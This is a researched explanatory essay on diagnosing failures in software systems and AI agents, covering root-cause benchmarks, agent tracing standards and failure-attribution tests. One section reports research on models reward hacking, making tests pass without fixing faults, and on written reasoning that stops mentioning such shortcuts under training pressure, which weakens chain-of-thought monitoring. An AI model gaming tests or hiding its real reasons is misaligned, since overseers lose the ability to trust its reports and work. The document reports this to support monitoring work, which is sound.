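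In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested whether a complete record would remove these difficulties in a different kind of system. They ran three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) on a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor with about 3,500 transistors. They could record the state of every transistor at every moment, so the system was fully observable in Kalman's sense.

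Jonas and Kording then analysed the processor with methods that neuroscientists use on brains. In one test, they disabled transistors one at a time to see which games still ran. Some transistors were necessary for only one game. A researcher who knew nothing about processors might call one of these a "Donkey Kong transistor", even though it performs a basic operation that the other two games happened not to need. Jonas and Kording also found some transistors whose activity tracked the brightness of the picture but that had no direct role in producing it.

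The analyses found real patterns, including signals related to the processor's clock. But they didn't recover the chip's known organisation into registers that hold numbers, a unit that does arithmetic, and circuits that decode instructions.

The methods were at fault, not the data. Someone who suspected that the chip was adding binary numbers could have checked this in the same recordings. She could also have written short programs that exercise one instruction at a time, which would be far more informative than three games. Jonas and Kording would accept much of this criticism, since they wanted neuroscientists to test their methods on systems that people already understand. It also applies to engineers who expect more telemetry to bring understanding, because the recordings were enough only for someone who had a good idea of what to look for.

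Software engineers can also read the source code, so the experiment's warning applies more to automatic analysis of telemetry than to engineers who know their system.

### How a root-cause benchmark works

Researchers now run controlled tests mainly on AI models. They build a benchmark, which is a collection of failures with known causes, then give a model the telemetry from each failure and compare its answer with the recorded cause. *OpenRCA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 335 failures from three systems (a telecom database, a bank and an online market), along with 68 gigabytes of logs, metrics and traces.

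A typical question gives the model a 30-minute window in which a failure occurred and asks for the component that failed, the time the failure started, the reason, or some combination of these. The prompt lists every possible component and reason, so those parts are multiple choice. The model scores a point only if it gets every requested part right. For example, if a question asks for the component and the reason, a model that names the right server but gives memory instead of disk as the reason scores nothing.

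The choice of cases matters as much as the scoring. Xu and colleagues had 412 failures for OpenRCA before three experienced engineers checked whether the telemetry pointed to the labelled cause. They removed 77 (19%) because the telemetry was missing, revealed no cause, or pointed to a different one. This is sensible for a test of models, since nobody can fairly mark an answer that the data don't support. But it means OpenRCA measures only how well a model diagnoses failures whose causes are in the telemetry.

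In the first tests, the best model, Claude 3.5, solved only 38 cases (11.34%), using an agent that wrote and ran programs to analyse the data. Without the agent, it solved 18, even though engineers had chosen the 53 most useful of 1,263 metrics in advance. The benchmark's public leaderboard, Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025), lists GPT-4o in second place with 8.96%.

### Sixteen ways to reason badly

These scores don't show where the models went wrong. Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, using 48,000 runs on two sets of failures, one of them from OpenRCA's online market. They removed most of the data handling by giving each model a list of alerts and a description of how the system's parts were connected. Each model then proposed three explanations.

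The six models, all open ones that a company could run on its own machines, still did poorly. The best model gave the right component and fault type among its three explanations in 36% of cases on the easier set, but in only 9% on the online market.

Riddell and colleagues then classified the models' mistakes into 16 types. Some are general, such as making up evidence or claiming that an effect came before its cause. Others are specific to diagnosis, such as blaming the component that reports a symptom for the fault behind it. Four mistakes were the clearest signs of a wrong answer:

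- settling on one explanation too early
- repeating steps without making progress
- choosing evidence arbitrarily
- keeping a belief after later evidence had contradicted it

When a run contained one of these, a correct answer was at least 45% less likely. GPT-5 classified 3,073 of the runs, and two of the researchers checked only 30 of its classifications, though they agreed closely.

The researchers also withheld one type of alert at a time. Without metrics, the models were worse at locating the fault, and without logs they were worse at identifying its type. But they often did better without traces, even though traces could help the developers in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. Riddell and colleagues found that the models focused on which service had called which and left out other connections, such as two services running on the same machine. The trace alerts were also numerous and noisy.

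### What newer models can locate

Later systems score much higher on OpenRCA. Gopal and Krishnan (2026), in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, report results for RCAFlow, an agent that follows written troubleshooting procedures. It solved between 34% and 47% of the cases in each of the three software systems, or about 130 of the 335 cases overall. With the same telemetry but without its knowledge base, a set of rules for handling faults, it solved only about 40.

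Gopal and Krishnan tested the value of such knowledge more carefully. OpenRCA's market has two separate deployments, which share a layout and the same types of fault. The researchers gave an AI model the correct answers for one deployment, had it work out what evidence pointed to each, and turned the results into general rules. They then tried the rules on the other deployment:

| Rules given to the model | Cases solved |
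|---|---|
| None | 14.1% |
| Written from the names of the faults and metrics alone | 19.2% |
| Written by hand from past cases | 24.4% |
| Derived automatically from past cases | 35.9% |

The model had the same evidence in all four conditions, so for at least a fifth of these failures, the data were enough to explain the failure only if the reader knew what the patterns meant. An engineer who has worked on one deployment for years would presumably have the same kind of advantage on the other. It is unknown how much these rules would help with a new type of fault.

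The newest results cover only locating faults. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, selected 90 cases from eight public collections and asked several AI models which component was at fault. In the best run, GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex, a general coding agent, ranked the right component first in 88.9% of cases. The run took under five minutes per case and cost about 26 cents. In the median case, a random guess would have been right 3.45% of the time. The 88.9% is not directly comparable with the 11% on OpenRCA, which also requires the reason for the fault and its time.

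Bi and colleagues' main finding is that models did best when free to decide what to examine. With GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, Codex, which leaves that choice to the model, got 69% of cases right, while the best of five published agents with built-in procedures got 54%. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, another cheaper model, Codex got 86% and the best of the five got 63%. That agent, which had set OpenRCA's first record, got only 32% with Luna. The best purely statistical method got 39%.

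In one case, a fault made an online shop's inventory service unreachable, and its requests fell from about 1,450 a minute to none. The service reported no errors because it had no requests to process, but the shopping-cart service logged hundreds of refused connections to it. Codex compared every part of the system before and during the fault, read those log lines and identified the inventory service as the source. One of the published agents followed a procedure that did not include reading the logs, and wrongly identified the cart service. A statistical method ranked the fall in inventory requests second to last among 373 measurements because it searched only for increases.

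Better models were also more consistent. Over three attempts at each case, GPT-6 Luna gave both right and wrong answers on about a third of the cases, while GPT-6.1 Sol did so on 7–8%.

### Right answers without the evidence

Naming the faulty component is only the second of the four grades of understanding. In *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) present a benchmark that also checks the explanation and the evidence for it. They ran two applications, Online Boutique (a demonstration shop with 11 services) and TrainTicket, on Kubernetes, software that manages programs across many machines. They injected 57 types of fault, such as a full storage quota, a wrong database password or a bug in the code.

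Wang and colleagues confirmed that each fault had produced the intended symptoms, then saved the system's responses to 12 diagnostic tools. An AI agent can ask for one service's logs, another's settings or a source code file, and it gets what the real system returned at the time, so every agent investigates the same failure. There are 754 such cases.

An answer counts as right only if it gives both the correct component and the correct type of fault. Wang and colleagues call the share of right answers the joint accuracy. They also wrote down, for each case, which facts an investigator would need in order to confirm the diagnosis. In one case, Kubernetes was looking for copies of the currency service that carried two labels, but the running copies had only one of them. The agent had to find out that:

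1. requests for the service had nowhere to go
2. Kubernetes required both labels
3. the running copies lacked the second label

An agent could establish the last two facts separately or read both in one configuration file. If it found only the first two, it could guess that the labels didn't match, but it wouldn't have checked.

Eleven models took the test, with up to 20 steps per case. This table gives the results for five of them:

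| Model | Online Boutique: right | Online Boutique: evidence complete | TrainTicket: right | TrainTicket: evidence complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 78% | 65% | 53% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 73% | 57% | 63% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 72% | 64% | 56% | 42% |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 39% | 68% | 40% |
| Qwen3-14B | 42% | 55% | 25% | 39% |

The best joint accuracy was 78% on Online Boutique and 68% on TrainTicket. On Online Boutique, every model was better at locating the fault than at explaining it. GPT-5 identified the right component in 86% of cases and the right type of fault in 69%. Scores depended heavily on the type of fault. On TrainTicket, GPT-5 solved 88% of the easy cases but none of the hard ones, which were slowdowns that left every service looking healthy. The best model on the hard cases solved 29% of them.

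GPT-5 often gave the right answer without having confirmed it. Its investigations break down as follows, with the figures marked "about" calculated from the others:

| Diagnosis | Evidence | Online Boutique | TrainTicket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Complete | about 35% | about 39% |
| Right | Incomplete | 33.1% | 29.4% |
| Wrong | Complete | 3.9% | 1.5% |
| Wrong | Incomplete | about 28% | about 30% |

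An overly strict answer key might have caused part of this gap, so Wang and colleagues examined 100 investigations by three models that reached the right answer but didn't count as confirmed. In five, the agent had established the cause in a valid way that the key didn't include. In 73, it had stopped at a revealing log line without tracing where the error came from. In the other 22, it had guessed while its evidence still fit another fault.

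In one case, an agent correctly reported that someone had added an artificial delay to the product catalogue's code, which contained an instruction to pause for three seconds. But the agent never opened the code. It had seen that the service had become very slow with no relevant errors, and an overloaded processor could also have caused that.

Other studies have found the same pattern. *DataTrace* (2026) mentions that OpenRCA's successor, OpenRCA 2.0, also found that many correct answers lacked supporting evidence, and that another group found "lucky" passes among coding agents.

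### Whether a right answer is enough

An operator might reply, with good reason, that none of this matters if the diagnosis is right, because she only needs a fix that works. Engineers themselves often resolve an incident before they can explain it, and experienced ones skip steps. Someone who has seen the same error message 50 times may be right to act on it at once.

During a real incident, an operator has no answer key to check a diagnosis against. When GPT-5's evidence was complete, its diagnosis was right about 90% of the time on Online Boutique and 96% on TrainTicket. When the evidence was incomplete, it was right 54% and 49% of the time, respectively. An operator who saw only the answers could not distinguish these cases and would have to give every answer the same 68% chance of being right.

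Some of this difference arises because easy faults are easier both to confirm and to name. Making an agent gather more evidence therefore wouldn't necessarily raise its accuracy to 90%, but the evidence would help the operator decide which diagnoses to act on. Even without Wang and colleagues' list of required facts, she could see, for example, that an agent had blamed a piece of code without reading it.

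A correct label can also be too vague to act on. In one TrainTicket case, the login service was trying to reach its database at port 34001. An agent diagnosed an invalid port because connections to that address failed, but it never looked up the port the database was using, 3306. The operator would have to find that port before she could fix the problem.

How much confirmation a diagnosis needs therefore depends on what the operator plans to do with it. If she can undo a release and restore it within a minute or so each way, a diagnosis that is right half the time is worth trying. The same diagnosis is a poor basis for deleting data or for removing a lock from a Hadoop cluster that is already degraded. If she only wants to know whether the failure will return, the repair may not show this, because restarting a service can temporarily clear many different faults.

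An agent can also collect all the evidence it needs and still give the wrong diagnosis. Qwen3-14B did this in 21.7% of all cases on Online Boutique. This is the software equivalent of Jonas and Kording's result, in which the analysis failed even though all the facts were available. Wang and colleagues' measure records only which evidence an agent looked at, so it doesn't show how well the agent interpreted that evidence.

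Agents can be made more thorough. When Wang and colleagues ran GLM-5.1 inside Codex and allowed up to 50 tool calls, it gathered complete evidence in 83% of the Online Boutique cases, compared with 68% in a simpler program. Its accuracy rose from 81% to 86%, but it used about 2.3 times as much text. On TrainTicket, it gathered complete evidence in 81% of cases but diagnosed only 67% correctly, so gathering evidence was no longer the main difficulty.

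### Real incidents

Companies rarely publish the telemetry from real outages, but some publish written reports. For *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) collected 950 of these reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian. They removed any sentence that revealed the cause, had a model summarise the rest, and asked eight models to work out what had gone wrong.

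The researchers checked 375 answers from three of the models by hand. Only 99 (26.4%) were correct. Of those 99, seven matched the company's explanation precisely, and most of the rest left out details.

This test is much harder than the others, and in one respect unfair, because the models had no telemetry and couldn't investigate, and a summary of symptoms is often not enough to determine a cause. In one incident, customers of Google's cloud services couldn't attach files to support requests because of a configuration change in the software that distributes traffic. The model's answer was a fault in the upload service or the database behind it, which fit the summary equally well. A careful engineer might have declined to answer, but the models did so in only 16 of the 375 cases.

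CloudIR-Bench is more useful as a warning about scoring. Researchers often grade written explanations automatically, by how closely their wording or meaning resembles the official explanation. The wrong answer about file uploads scored well because it was partly right. Explanations of incidents tend to state an effect and its cause, and the model had repeated the effect from the summary and invented the cause. A wrong explanation can sound right to a tired engineer for the same reason.

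In the tests that do include telemetry, most or all of the failures were deliberate. Injected faults differ from real incidents in several ways, most of which make them easier to diagnose:

- **There is one fault.** Roblox's engineers had to separate two.
- **Someone has already detected it.** Bi and colleagues gave every model the period of the failure and a normal period to compare it with.
- **The cause is on a list.** During a real outage, the true cause may be something nobody has thought of.
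- **The records contain the answer.** Besides the 77 failures that OpenRCA's engineers removed, Wang and colleagues rejected 46 of 800 planned faults that had no stable or diagnosable symptoms. Bi and colleagues excluded 56 of the 542 cases they screened because neither an AI judge nor an automatic check found any evidence of the fault.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025) argues that some fault collections are too simple and may make diagnostic methods look better than they are. Of the 9,152 faults injected for its own, more demanding collection, only 1,430 remained after validation.

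An injected fault also has a definite root cause, but resilience engineers doubt that most real outages do. If researchers overload a processor on purpose, "processor overload" fully explains the fault. In a real company, someone would still have to find out what overloaded it.

Agents in Cloud-OpsBench are at a disadvantage because they can query a saved copy of the system but can't change anything, whereas engineers in the field often intervened to check an explanation. None of these benchmarks requires a model to predict what the system will do next, which would be a natural way to test whether it has understood the failure. Bi and colleagues and Wang and colleagues didn't give their cases to engineers, so it isn't known whether 89% or 68% is better or worse than a person would do.

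Newer models have replaced most of those in these tests, including Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o, which set OpenRCA's first scores, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were tested in Cloud-OpsBench. They have also replaced the open models that Riddell and colleagues studied, GPT-6.1 Sol, and GPT-4.1, the strongest of the three models whose answers Tran and colleagues checked by hand. Bi and colleagues couldn't afford to test Anthropic's Fable and Opus or Google's Argon. The accuracy figures therefore probably understate what AI can do today. It is less certain that the newest models also confirm their answers more often, because GPT-5 had one of the best accuracies in Cloud-OpsBench but also one of the widest gaps between how often it was right and how often it had checked its answer.

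## What the records of AI agents contain and leave out

Companies need records of what their AI agents did, because an agent that can issue refunds or change a live system can make expensive mistakes. To keep these records, they have mostly adapted their existing tracing tools. An agent trace has the same structure as the trace of a slow checkout, but it can also contain the instructions that agents gave one another and the reasons they wrote down for their decisions.

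### Spans for agents

To search a database or send an email, a language model writes a request to use a tool, and an ordinary program carries it out. The program returns the result to the model, which then generates its next action. Each of these steps has a start, an end and a cause, so a trace can record it as a span.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* gives the steps standard names, so that different tools can record them in the same way:

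| Step | Name of the operation |
|---|---|
| A model writes a reply or asks for a tool | `chat` |
| A program runs the tool | `execute_tool` |
| An agent searches a store of documents | `retrieval` |
| A person or another agent sets an agent to work | `invoke_agent` |

The list has no separate operation for a handoff, in which one agent passes work to another. Honeycomb advises developers to have the calling agent record an `invoke_agent` span and the called agent record its own steps under its own name. The list has no separate operation for memory either. If an agent searches its notes from last week, the search may appear as a retrieval or as an ordinary tool call, depending on how the developer built it.

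The conventions always require only the operation and the company providing the model. They also recommend recording the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and the reason the model stopped writing. With these fields, an engineer can see which agent called which, how many tokens each step used, and whether an answer was cut off by a length limit. An agent stuck in a loop would show up as a long run of similar tool calls.

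The conventions include fields for an agent's standing instructions and chat history, which stay empty unless a developer opts in. Google's Dapper also left out message contents, but the omission matters more with agents. An engineer can read the checkout service's code to learn what it sends to the payment service. An agent writes a new message each time, so there may be no way to find out what a message contained if nobody saved it.

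### An unfinished standard

OpenTelemetry labels these conventions "Development", which means they can still change, and they have changed often. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes in every version from 1.37 to 1.41. Among other things, the developers added a way to record evaluations of an agent's output, renamed the field for the model's provider, and split the span for invoking an agent into two kinds. A later copy also has a span for a whole workflow.

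OpenTelemetry told developers of existing tools not to switch to the new field names by default, so both old and new names are in use. Fngi (2026), in *Day 29｜展望*, part of a Chinese-language series on monitoring agents, warns that if a dashboard filters by a field's name and an update changes that name, the dashboard can lose part of its data without any error. Fngi considers the description of single model calls fairly mature, but not the description of how several agents work together.

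Coverage is improving. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic began a public beta that lets developers send traces of Claude agents to the observability tools they already use. Agents built on other frameworks may still need custom work, which OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) described in November as taking substantial engineering time for each framework. OpenTelemetry has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of this work, with engineers reviewing the plan and the code.

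TinyFish's *the otel genai spec has an implicit reader* points out that OpenTelemetry's generative AI conventions suit a developer better than an auditor. The fields for an agent's name, identifier and version show which software ran, but not who authorised it to act or under what limits.

### AgentTrace's three kinds of record

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley have proposed a more ambitious format. AlSayyad, Huang and Pal (2026), in *AgentTrace*, divide an agent's activity into operational, cognitive and contextual records:

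- **Operational** records cover the agent's own program: which function ran, for how long, and whether it failed.
- **Cognitive** records cover exchanges with the language model, including prompts, replies, plans and written reasoning.
- **Contextual** records cover dealings with the outside world, such as web requests, database queries and files.

AgentTrace collects these without changes to the agent's code. When the agent starts, AgentTrace wraps each of the agent's public functions in code that logs the start of a call with a summary of its inputs, runs the original function, and logs the result or error. If the model's reply contains a marked-off passage of reasoning, AgentTrace cuts it out, stores it as a cognitive record and returns the rest. The three kinds of record share a trace identifier, so an engineer can go from a plan to the database query that followed it.

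This is a sensible design, and linking plans to their effects is its most useful part. But the paper gives no test results to support its claims of low overhead and reliable failure attribution. The cognitive records contain text that the model produced, although AlSayyad and colleagues describe them as capturing the agent's "internal deliberations". AgentTrace can extract reasoning only when it is marked off in the model's reply.

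### A refund with a missing condition

Suppose an employee of the online shop gives a lead agent this task: refund the $6 delivery fee on every order that arrived late last week, except orders the shop has already refunded. The lead agent delegates the work to three others. The trace, leaving out the model calls, looks like this:

| Span | Parent | Message or result, if recorded |
|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent lead` | none | Refund the $6 delivery fee on every order that arrived late last week, except orders already refunded |
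| `invoke_agent orders` | lead | List every order that arrived late last week |
| `execute_tool search_orders` | orders | 640 orders found |
| `invoke_agent payments` | lead | Refund $6 on each of these 640 orders |
| `execute_tool issue_refunds` | payments | 640 refunds issued |
| `invoke_agent email` | lead | Tell these 640 customers about their refund |
| `execute_tool send_emails` | email | 640 emails sent |

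Of the 640 orders, 45 had already been refunded. The lead agent left out the exception for these orders when it wrote to the orders agent, so the shop refunded those customers twice and lost $270. Every span is marked successful because every tool did what an agent asked. The valve indicator at Three Mile Island had a similar flaw, since it showed only that the valve had been commanded to close, not whether it had closed.

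What an engineer can learn depends heavily on whether the shop recorded the right-hand column:

| Grade of understanding | Trace without messages | Trace with messages and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | No | Yes, if someone compares the handoffs with the original request |
| Locate | No | Yes, the handoff to the orders agent |
| Explain | No | A stated reason at most |
| Predict | No | No, without further runs |

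Detection is less certain than it appears in the table, because someone has to make the comparison. The trace contains no error to search for and no unusual delay, and a customer who receives $6 too much may not complain.

*Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes two failures in which the agent's records look normal. In the first, a patient asks a medical scheduling agent to keep an existing appointment until a new one is confirmed. The agent cancels the old appointment first and then can't find a new one, but every tool call returns a success code. In the second, an expenses agent classifies a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and reimburses it. The trace contains the normal sequence of steps, but not the basis for the classification.

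Software that reads the messages can detect such errors, at least in simple cases. Wang, Pei and colleagues ran 32 short tasks three times each and altered one decision in 72 of the 96 runs, for example by making the agent skip a policy check. A language model with access to the messages, tool calls and results flagged all 72 faulty runs and none of the others. The mistakes were planted and the workflows had only about eight steps, so real mistakes in longer runs may be harder to detect.

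The missing exception is easy to find once someone looks for it, because the request and the handoff are both in plain English, but it is harder to explain why it was left out. Suppose the lead agent's written reasoning includes the sentence "The payments tool skips orders that already have a refund." The engineer checks and finds that the tool doesn't skip them. The agent seems to have left out the exception because it was wrong about the tool.

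She can test this explanation by rerunning the lead agent on the same inputs, stopping each run before any money moves. Suppose the agent omits the exception in 6 of 50 runs. She then adds a sentence to the tool's description warning that the tool does not skip such orders. If the mistaken belief caused the omissions, they should nearly disappear. If the agent still omits the exception in 5 of the next 50 runs, the stated reason probably wasn't the cause.

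The first 50 runs also suggest that the agent will probably omit the exception roughly 5% to 24% of the time on this task, whatever the cause. None of this was in the original trace, though the engineer needed the inputs saved in it to repeat the task.

### Easier to read than ordinary traces

Someone who can't read code can follow the refund trace. The employee who set the task could compare her request with the message to the orders agent and see what the message left out. The trace of the slow checkout contained no clue to why the fraud service was slow. An agent trace at least contains a possible explanation that an engineer can test.

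Agents can also be easier to rerun. Wang, Pei and colleagues note that an engineer can often use saved data to restore an agent's state at a given moment, including its memory and intermediate results. Roblox's engineers could not have recreated their outage that way, because it depended on the load from thousands of servers. But restoring an agent doesn't reverse the actions it took, so the 45 extra refunds would still be in customers' accounts.

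Ordinary language also makes omissions harder to detect. In an example from Wang, Pei and colleagues, one agent approves a refund but labels the reason `reason` when the refund program expects `refund_reason_code`. The program rejects the request with an error, which anyone can find in the log. A handoff written in sentences has no required fields, so a program can't automatically check whether one is missing. The shop could regain some of this protection by giving every handoff a compulsory field for exceptions.

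### Harder to rely on

Engineers can usually look up an ordinary program's rules in its source code. An agent also has source code, but it only passes text to the model and carries out the reply. The decision to leave out the exception came from billions of numbers inside the model, which contain no written rule about refunds.

The same input can also lead to different behaviour, because models usually choose each word partly at random. OpenTelemetry's conventions include a field for the seed, the number that starts the random choices, but they describe requests with the same seed only as "more likely" to give the same result. One successful rerun therefore proves little. An agent that makes a mistake in 12% of runs will complete ten runs in a row without that mistake about 28% of the time.

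Wang, Pei and colleagues suggest recording data from inside the model, such as its internal activity and the probabilities it gave to possible next words. Companies that run an open model on their own machines can do this. Low probabilities might show that the model was unsure, which would help detect problems. But having every internal value doesn't guarantee that anyone can explain the result, as Jonas and Kording found with a complete recording of a processor.

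### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

The most distinctive part of an agent trace is the reasoning a model writes before it acts, often called its chain of thought. It can be very revealing. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, includes the reasoning of an advanced model that was asked to repair a small collection of code but was "reward hacking" instead. This means earning a good score without doing the task properly, for example by making a test pass without fixing the fault it checks for. An engineer who saw only a passing test might have accepted the work.

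Models don't always mention such shortcuts in their written reasoning. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments in which openly available models learned during training to take shortcuts in various settings. In some of the experiments, the researchers also penalised a model for drifting too far from its original behaviour, a common training practice. Those models still took shortcuts, but their reasoning described a real attempt to solve the problem. Plausibly, the penalty kept the writing close to its old style while the solutions changed. Anyone who relied on the reasoning would have been misled about what the model did.

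Google published measurements of a related effect in October 2026. In a small training run, the training process could see the model's written reasoning as well as its solutions, and so could penalise open mentions of shortcuts. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its safety report on a newer model, gives the results, and Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes them:

| Measure | Change during training |
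|---|---|
| Words associated with shortcuts in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with shortcuts | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

An engineer who tracked shortcuts by counting those words would have concluded that the problem was more than half solved while it was getting worse. If shortcuts rose in line with the features of the solutions, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46.

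In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so pressure on the reasoning probably caused the change. But the run was small and did not contribute to any model Google released, so the figures don't measure how often a released model leaves out its real reasons.

At the end of that run, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts. A mention of a shortcut in written reasoning is therefore good evidence that the model took one, but the lack of a mention is much weaker evidence that it didn't. The value of written reasoning also varies by model. Cheng points out that some models can control what appears in their reasoning much better than others, and that one of Google's models came out before the benchmark for measuring this existed. A company that changes models may need to reconsider how far it trusts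 the reasoning in its traces, even if their format stays the same.

### Four hundred and twenty-four hours of reading

A busy agent also writes more than anyone can read. In Surfing Complexity's *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, Hochstein discusses Anthropic's study of its own staff. Reading everything Claude writes in a week would take 12 hours in marketing and communications, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. The figures are presumably for one person's agents, since 12 hours would be very little for a whole marketing department.

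Anthropic's calculation assumes that a token is 0.75 words and that people read 250 words a minute. At those rates, 424 hours of reading is about 6.4 million words, or 8.5 million tokens. Both assumptions suit English prose better than code. Code usually contains fewer words per token, which would reduce the reading time, but people read it much more slowly when they want to understand it. If half of the words were code and an engineer read that half at 100 words a minute, the total would rise to about 740 hours. To finish in a 40-hour week, she would need to read 2,650 words a minute, so no reasonable change to the assumptions makes the task possible.

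She doesn't need to read it all, but searching and sampling work less well for agents than for web servers. Engineers search a web server's logs, count the errors and open the few records that look odd. An agent's mistake, like the missing exception, may have no error code or keyword to search for. Reading a random tenth of the sessions would take about 42 hours and would still have a 90% chance of missing any given bad session.

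Checking whether handoffs omit part of the original request requires understanding the request, which in practice means using another language model. Anthropic's staff already have some agents review the output of others. This makes it possible to check more records than people could read, but people then have to know how often the reviewing model is right.

### Why the records are still worth keeping

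Suppose the shop's accountants find the 45 double refunds two months later, and nobody saved the messages. The employee may have forgotten to mention the exception, the lead agent may have failed to pass it on, or the orders agent may have received it and ignored it. The bank statements are identical in all three cases, but the first calls for clearer requests, the second for a change to the lead agent and the third for a change to the orders agent. Running the task again won't show which one happened, because nobody knows exactly what the employee asked for. Someone with the messages could find out in a minute or two.

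Storage space is a weak reason not to keep agents' records. The 6.4 million words in Anthropic's estimate would take up about 40 megabytes as plain text, less than many phone videos. A trace can grow much larger if it saves the whole conversation at every model call. If an agent makes 200 calls and each adds 1,000 tokens, such a trace will store about 100 times as much text as the conversation. Developers can avoid this by saving each message once.

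Privacy is a better reason, because the messages may contain customers' names, addresses and complaints. A company can restrict who reads them and delete them after a fixed period, but it can then no longer use the deleted messages to answer later questions.

A model's reasoning is worth keeping even when it is unreliable. Google was able to measure the growth in unmentioned shortcuts in a past training run because it still had both the model's reasoning and its solutions and could compare them.

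## Tests of explaining AI agents' failures from their records

In the refund example, an engineer with the saved messages could find the dropped exception within minutes. Since 2025, researchers have tested how often AI models can make this kind of diagnosis from the records of failed runs. They call this failure attribution, which means identifying the agent and the step that caused a multi-agent task to fail. By October 2026, one of the best methods identified the right agent in two-thirds of cases and the right step in more than half. But many failures may not be attributable to a single step.

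### How researchers score a diagnosis

In a typical test, a language model called the judge reads the record of a failed run and must name the agent and step that caused the failure. Researchers compare its answers with labels that people have agreed on. In some tests, the judge must also give the reason.

The agent at fault is easier to identify than the step because the same agent usually acts several times, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains. A judge that blamed the lead agent's message to the email agent for the double refunds would have the wrong step but the right agent. Guessing also works better for agents, since a random choice among four is right a quarter of the time. For this reason, *DCFA* (2026), which proposes one attribution method, doesn't report agent accuracy.

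Reasons are harder to mark, because two people can describe the same mistake in different words. One solution is a fixed list of failure types. The best-known, MAST, has 14 types in three groups: poorly specified tasks, poor coordination between agents, and poor checking of results. Six annotators developed it from runs of seven multi-agent systems on more than 200 tasks. After repeatedly comparing their labels, they reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. People can therefore apply the categories consistently, but a label such as "ignored other agent's input" doesn't explain why the agent ignored it.

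Another solution is to have a second model score the written explanation. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), GPT-5.1 compares each explanation with human-written ones and scores it from 1 to 10. Two other models ranked the judges in much the same order as GPT-5.1 did. This suggests the scoring is consistent, but the same plausible wrong answer could fool all three models.

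### Who&When

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced the first widely used dataset, Who&When, which contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Software assembled all but one of these systems, each to answer a single question. The exception is Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents that can browse the web and read files.

Zhang and colleagues call a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If Z is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, then:

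`step t is decisive if Z(run) = 1 and Z(run with step t corrected) = 0`

When several steps meet this condition, the earliest counts as the answer. Three experts spent 84 hours reading the logs and applying the definition, about 27 minutes per failure. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their first labels and settled those by discussion.

GPT-4o then tried to reproduce the labels. In the tests below, it also had the correct answer to the question that the agents had failed to solve:

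| Method | Right agent: assembled systems | Right agent: Magentic-One | Right step: assembled systems | Right step: Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Whole log at once | 54.3% | 55.2% | 12.5% | 5.3% |
| One step at a time | 35.2% | 34.5% | 25.5% | 7.0% |
| Repeatedly choosing a half of the log | 44.1% | 51.7% | 24.0% | 6.9% |

Reading the whole log helped the judge identify the agent responsible for a failure, but in the assembled systems, a judge that read the whole log identified the step less accurately than guessing would. Including tests where the judge wasn't given the correct answer, the best average accuracies were 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step, from different methods. Step accuracy fell to nearly zero on the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps.

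The judge was more useful for spotting patterns across failures. All three methods correctly identified which Magentic-One agent had made the most decisive errors, so a team could use the judge to decide which agent to improve, even if it couldn't rely on the explanation of any one failure.

### More errors and longer records

Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *TRAIL*, asked judges to find every error in a run, not just the decisive one. Four annotators found 841 errors in 148 traces of web research and software repair, recorded in OpenTelemetry's format. Only four traces had no errors, even though the collection includes successful runs, so a success rate can miss a good deal of bad behaviour. In one trace, an agent wrote that it would call a search agent, but then ran code that only printed the task.

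To meet the strictest scoring standard, a model must identify both the location and the type of an error. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model of 2025, scored 18.3% on the research traces and 5.0% on the software traces. The average research trace was about 287,000 tokens long, more than some of the models could read.

A year later, results were much better. In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) tested a framework from their company, Deepchecks, in which GPT-5.4 judges each span separately and then assesses the whole run. The framework scored 61.6% on the research traces and 63.8% on the software traces, compared with 14.6% and 1.4% for the same model reading whole traces.

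These percentages are shares of the errors that a judge reported, not of all the errors in the traces. A judge that reported one error per faulty trace and was always right would score 100% but miss more than 80% of the errors. On a separate measure, which penalises missed error types but ignores location, the framework scored 0.55 and 0.70 out of 1.

### Finding the cause as well as the step

In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) collected 170 failed agent runs and labelled each with the first failure from which the agent did not recover and one of nine causes. Three people independently labelled 30 runs, with an average agreement (kappa) of 0.89.

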